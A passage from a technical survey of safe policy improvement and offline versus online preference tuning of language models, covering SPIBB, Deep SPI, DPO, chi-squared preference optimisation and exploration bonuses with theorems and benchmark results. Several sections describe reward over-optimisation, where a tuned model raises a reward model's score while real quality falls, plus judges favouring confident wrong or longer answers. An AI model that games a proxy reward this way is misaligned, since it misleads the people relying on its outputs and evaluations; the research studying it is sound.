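On average, the two pretrained policies ended up performing worse than a learner that had never seen the batch. Lock-in may be part of the reason, though MBPO also plans with a learned model and the other two do not. In the third row, where the data include expert behaviour and the task hasn't changed, the methods that stayed with one pretrained policy did better than HiP3. This fits the bandit theory, because there is little to gain from exploring in that case.

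Keeping several policies seems to help, since a version of HiP3 with a single policy scored lower on all 12 changed tasks. But HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online training, when a guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline matters most. Its UCB rule also learns from the immediate reward, so it doesn't credit a policy for leading to better states later.

### What has been proved only for bandits

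HiP3's convergence theorem covers only the offline training of the policies, not their performance in use. Neither SOOPER nor the algorithms for conservative exploration have OTO's guarantee that a learner stays close to both UCB and LCB for any horizon. Sentenac and colleagues expect their idea to work beyond bandits but have proved it only for bandits. Chandak and colleagues list several open problems even for linear bandits, including batches collected by a method that adapted to earlier results, and differences between the batch and the online environment.

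Extending this to MDPs is difficult because the safe option must still be safe after the agent has tried something else. A website can return to layout A after any number of failures, but a robot that has explored its way onto a narrow ledge needs a fallback policy that works on ledges. If the batch came from an operator who avoided ledges, it gives little evidence that the robot has such a policy. SOOPER's proof assumes a fallback with low enough cost in every state.

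### When safe updates repeat

Many organisations deploy a fixed policy for a while, collect data from it and retrain. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the growing-batch setting. It allows thorough checks before each release, but a guarantee for one update weakens over a series of updates.

Suppose each new policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ worse than the one before. The failure probabilities can add up, as they do when HCPI is repeated, and so can the losses. After k updates, the last policy may be kζ worse than the original. If the baseline saves 78% of patients, ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, ten updates guarantee a survival rate of only 58%, with probability at least 50%. In practice the policies would probably improve, since each update aims for a higher return, but the guarantee does not rule out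 a steady decline.

If the total slack over ten updates must stay at 0.02, each update can have a slack ζ of only 0.002. In SPIBB's formula, the number of records needed per state-action pair grows with 1/ζ², so each update would need 100 times as many records as it would with a slack of 0.02. Dividing δ by ten increases that number much less, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Pooling all past batches provides more records per pair, but SPIBB's proof assumes that the current baseline collected the data, and earlier policies collected most of a pooled batch.

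Alternatively, the hospital could test every new policy against the original 78%. Slack would then stop accumulating, but a policy that had reached 85% could be replaced by one at 78%. The hospital would protect most of the gain by raising the floor after each success to a level it can certify from the data.

*Deep SPI* uses many small updates, each based on fresh data from the current policy. Each update must keep the probability of every action between 2 − C and C times its old value, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, a probability of 10% can change only to between 8% and 12%. Going from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 updates, so data on the effects of the change arrive long before it is complete. If states and actions are finite and the learner can compute each update exactly, the policy never gets worse and converges to the optimum.

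With a learned model, the theorem guarantees only that the real improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus an error ζ, which again can add up. This error can be large. With γ = 0.99, episodes of 100 steps and action probabilities that rise by at most 0.5% per update, an average error of 0.001 in the predicted reward gives a ζ of about 30, even if the model's transitions are perfect. For comparison, such an episode can return at most about 63 if rewards are at most 1. The practical algorithm also replaces the strict limit on probabilities with a penalty. In experiments on 57 Atari games, it matched or beat the standard algorithm PPO overall, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

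Repeated updates can also lead to lock-in. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) addresses this for industrial control by adding a term that rewards diversity, so that each deployment collects more informative data while staying within the range of past records. SPIBB explores a little without such a term, because it keeps taking rare actions as often as the baseline does. If doctors give a treatment to 1% of the 1,000 patients who reach a certain state each year, the treatment gains ten records a year under SPIBB and reaches a threshold of 50 after five years, whereas under LCB it might gain none.

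Neither SPIBB nor *Deep SPI* can introduce an action that the starting policy never takes. SPIBB copies the action's probability of zero, and *Deep SPI* can only scale that probability, which leaves it at zero. The convergence proof for *Deep SPI* therefore requires a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, which rules out a policy that pessimistic training has made deterministic.

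## The same choice in training language models on preference data

Developers often tune a language model on a fixed set of human choices between pairs of responses. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the baseline is the model before tuning, called the reference model. In the standard setting, the reference model also generates the responses that people compare. People can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so almost every action is missing from the data.

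The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r, and people prefer response a to response b with probability e^r(a)/(e^r(a) + e^r(b)). If a's reward is higher by 1, people choose it over b 73% of the time. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the recorded choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

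As training goes on, the score can keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls. This is called reward over-optimisation. It is another case of the optimizer's curse, because training favours the responses with the highest scores, and many of these are unlike any that people compared.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The standard safeguard is a penalty on departures from the reference model, π_ref. Developers maximise

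average of r̂(x, a) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂ is the reward model's score for response a to prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] over the responses that the new model π gives. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.5 more than another has its relative odds multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. A very large β leaves the baseline almost unchanged.

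Like SPIBB, this rule never introduces a response that has zero probability under the baseline. But it uses no counts, so for a given β it restrains the model equally whether people have compared a thousand pairs or a million. Also, the tuned model only has to beat the baseline on the reward model's score, which may be wrong.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets the same kind of policy without a separate reward model. It uses the formula in reverse, treating β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. It then fits π to the choices by minimising

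−Σ log σ( β log[π(a₊ | x)/π_ref(a₊ | x)] − β log[π(a₋ | x)/π_ref(a₋ | x)] ),

where a₊ is the preferred response, a₋ is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularization penalizes rare responses too weakly. If a model always gives a response that the reference model gave once in 100 times, its KL divergence from the reference model is log 100, or about 4.6. If the reference model gave that response once in 10,000 times, the divergence only doubles to about 9.2, although the data contain a hundredth as many examples of the response.

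Their illustration has four possible responses to one prompt, and 1,000 recorded pairs. The reference model gives an ordinary response, worth 0.5, half the time. Another common response is worth 0. The other two responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. Neither rare response appears in the data about 14% of the time, in which case the learner can't tell which is better and may pick the wrong one.

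The table shows what happens if it does. "KL" is the policy that DPO learns, and "χPO" is Huang and colleagues' alternative. The shortfall is relative to always giving the ordinary response.

| β | KL: chance of the bad rare response | KL: shortfall | χPO: chance of the bad rare response | χPO: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.02 |
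| 0.20 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.10 |

A larger β protects the KL policy from the bad response but also keeps it close to the reference model, which gives the worthless common response half the time. With the best β for each method, the KL policy falls short by about 0.03 and χPO by about 0.003. At β = 0.20, χPO does worse than the KL policy, so χPO still requires tuning β.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

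χPO, or chi-squared preference optimisation, adds a penalty based on the ratio π/π_ref itself. The average of this ratio over the new model's responses is a coverage coefficient, C(π). It equals 1 for the reference model, and 10,000 for a model that always gives a one-in-10,000 response. Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, C(π) is the chi-squared divergence. In practice, χPO replaces each log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio, and clips extreme values.

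To see why this acts as pessimism, let ε be the reward model's typical error on responses like those in the data. Ignoring constants, the argument has three steps:

1. On the responses of a policy π, the average error is at most √C(π)·ε. With ε = 0.05, that is 0.1 for a policy with a coefficient of 4, and 5 for one with a coefficient of 10,000.
2. For any β, √C(π)·ε is at most β·C(π) + ε²/(4β). After subtracting the penalty β·C(π), the learner can therefore overestimate any policy by at most ε²/(4β), however far it strays from the data.
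3. The learner can underestimate a comparison policy π by at most √C(π)·ε + β·C(π). The learned policy falls short of π by no more than the sum of the two amounts.

With β = ε/(2√C(π)), the total is 2ε√C(π). The data need to cover only the comparison policy, as in pessimistic value iteration. The reference model has C(π) = 1, so the guarantee also limits how far the tuned model can fall below this baseline. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.025, the limit is 0.1.

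The full bound is much looser because it contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. If R is 5, this factor is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues regard it as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. When two rewards differ by 5, people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, so each choice gives little information about the size of the gap. The best β also depends on the coverage of a policy that nobody knows in advance.

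They tested χPO on summarising online posts, using a language model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
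| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The usual setup, with β = 0.05 and one epoch, showed no significant difference. χPO did better when the penalty was weak or training was long, though χPO also lost quality after four epochs at β = 0.05.

### When KL regularisation is enough

Later theoretical results are more favourable to KL, partly because they use a different measure of success. If the goal is to maximise the penalised objective itself, with β fixed, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) traces this faster rate in the offline setting to a 2025 result that required the data to cover every policy.

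*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, the fast rate needs either coverage of all policies or a number of records that grows exponentially with η, which corresponds to 1/β. Pessimism reduces this to coverage of one policy and a number of records that grows only polynomially. The paper extends the pessimistic result to forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence.

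The exponential factor arises because the KL-optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β) when rewards lie between 0 and R. For R = 1, that is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 485 million when β is 0.05. The data therefore cover the target policy reasonably well under a strong penalty but may hardly cover it at all under a weak one. Under χPO's penalty, the corresponding factor is about 1 + R/β, or 21 at β = 0.05.

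Guarantees for problems with several steps require even more data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a fast rate for Q-learning without pessimism, with data covering only the regularised optimal policy. But its bound on the number of records needed includes a factor of e^(ηH(H+1)) for episodes of H steps. With five steps, this factor is about 20 if η is 0.1 and about 10 trillion if η is 1. This is an upper bound, so KL regularisation alone may need less data. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (November 2026) leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large temperatures, where the KL penalty is strong.

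χPO's theory assumes that the reference model generated the data, but developers often use comparisons of other models' responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) avoids this assumption by training an ensemble of models, deriving a reward from each and optimising the lowest reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, point out that two models can have similar word probabilities and still behave differently. For example, adding the single word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Their method penalises differences between the models' internal representations, and it consistently improved results across several models and tasks.

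### Optimism when people can judge new responses

Offline preference training mostly changes how often a model gives responses it could already produce. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that offline training can also miss failures that appear only in the tuned model's own outputs. Online RLHF collects new comparisons of those outputs, so a developer can correct an overestimate of their quality, and optimism becomes useful again.

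Fresh data alone may not be enough. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with two responses where the reference model rarely gives the better one. They prove that online DPO, which only samples from its current policy, can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 but only six when β = 0.05, so the result matters mainly when the penalty is weak.

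Their algorithm, XPO, compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model in each round. It then minimises the DPO loss plus

α Σ log π(ã | x), summed over the reference model's responses ã so far.

This term lowers the probability of familiar responses, which shifts probability to others. It is linked to optimism through DPO's formula for the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + V(x), where V(x) is the best penalised score available for the prompt. If a familiar response has a known reward, lowering its probability means raising V(x), which amounts to assuming that something better exists.

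The number of rounds XPO needs depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies under consideration, and its guarantee does not require the reference model to cover good responses. The bound still contains e^(2R), where R is the reward scale. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) removes this exponential dependence. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a regret bound that is polynomial in all the model's parameters, using a different way of sampling the responses to compare.

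After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with XPO and 27.3 with DPO, which lacks the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change such scores by three or four points.

### One term with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both attitudes into one method, VPO. Let ℓ(r) measure how badly a reward function r fits the recorded choices, and let J*(r) be the highest penalised score that any policy could reach if r were true. VPO picks the reward function that minimises

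ℓ(r) − s·α·J*(r),

with s = +1 when new preferences will arrive and s = −1 when the data are fixed. Suppose two reward functions fit the choices equally well, but one implies that the best policy would score 2 and the other that it would score 5. The online version adopts the second, as R-Max would, and collects data that test it. The offline version adopts the first.

Searching over reward functions would be awkward for a large model, so VPO rewrites the term using the policy. Choices reveal only differences between rewards, which leaves the zero point free. VPO sets the average reward of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal, to 0. Averaging DPO's formula for the reward over π_cal then gives

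J* = −β × average over π_cal of log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)].

VPO can therefore minimise

DPO loss + s·αβ × average over π_cal of log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)].

The extra term pulls the model towards π_cal in offline training, much like imitation, and pushes it away from π_cal in online training. XPO's term is essentially the online term with the reference model as π_cal.

Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both versions when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The offline guarantee is weaker than χPO's because it also depends on how well the data cover the learned policy. The offline version takes the form of DPO with an added imitation term, and Huang and colleagues prove that this method can fail for general classes of policies even when the data cover a good policy.

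The offline version of VPO did well in practice. On multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady on all three models tested. The online gains were less clear. After three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, VPO scored 22.2 on AlpacaEval 2, the same as DPO, and 7.61 to DPO's 7.46 on MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten.

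### Newer tests of exploration

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the reward form of the optimistic term. If the reward has no fixed zero point, a learner can raise J* by adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt. That leaves the policy unchanged, so under a KL penalty the bonus has no effect. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference model already gives often. Practical versions of VPO and XPO avoid this problem with adjustments such as the calibration policy.

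Their own bonus, GEB, directly favours responses with a low probability under the reference model. They compared the methods over three rounds of training, using a reward model to make the choices. The table shows win rates against the model before training.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

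On Llama, XPO and VPO did slightly worse than DPO with no bonus. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported.

Exploration helped more when Li and colleagues made good responses rare. They took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the starting model could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest and counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. DPO solved 23% of the problems from AIME 2025, a school competition, and the three versions of GEB solved 28–29%. On OlympiadBench, DPO solved 58% and the GEB versions solved 65–66%. An automatic checker verified the answers used in training, so these results did not depend on a reward model's scores.

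The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in four ways:

- **Offline** training took all its comparisons from the starting model.
- **Periodic** training collected new comparisons every 400 batches and retrained from scratch each time.
- **Online** training updated both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 prompts.
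- **Information-directed** training also estimated the uncertainty in the rewards, using an ensemble, and used it to choose which responses to compare.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. That gain combines the benefits of fresh data and of choosing informative comparisons. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion offline.

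Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Their KL penalty pulls the model towards a moving average of its own recent versions rather than towards the starting model, so the model can move far from the baseline in small steps, as in other methods that repeat safe updates.

### What the measured reward leaves out

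All these guarantees concern the reward that explains the judges' choices. If judges tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the confident answer has the higher reward by definition. Better coverage and a well-chosen penalty would then help the model learn to give the wrong answer.

In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the human choices. The same reward model determined the final win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a method learns to produce responses that this model rates highly. It cannot detect responses that the model overrates.

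Other measures can also change differently from the one used in training. In Xie and colleagues' test, XPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 9.1 to 29.4, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 30.4% to 29.5%. In Cen and colleagues' test, the average length of responses rose from 916 to 1,713 as the model improved on AlpacaEval 2. They reported a version of the score that corrects for length, because automatic judges tend to score longer answers higher.

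A single reward may not describe people's choices. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. One can then aim for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy are not enough to find it. They construct two problems that no method can reliably tell apart, so every method makes a substantial error on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

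Even where one reward fits the choices well, it is averaged over prompts, so a model can beat its baseline overall while giving worse medical advice or refusing fewer dangerous requests. A developer who needs a minimum standard on either has to measure it separately and set a separate limit for it, as with the cost limits in safe reinforcement learning.
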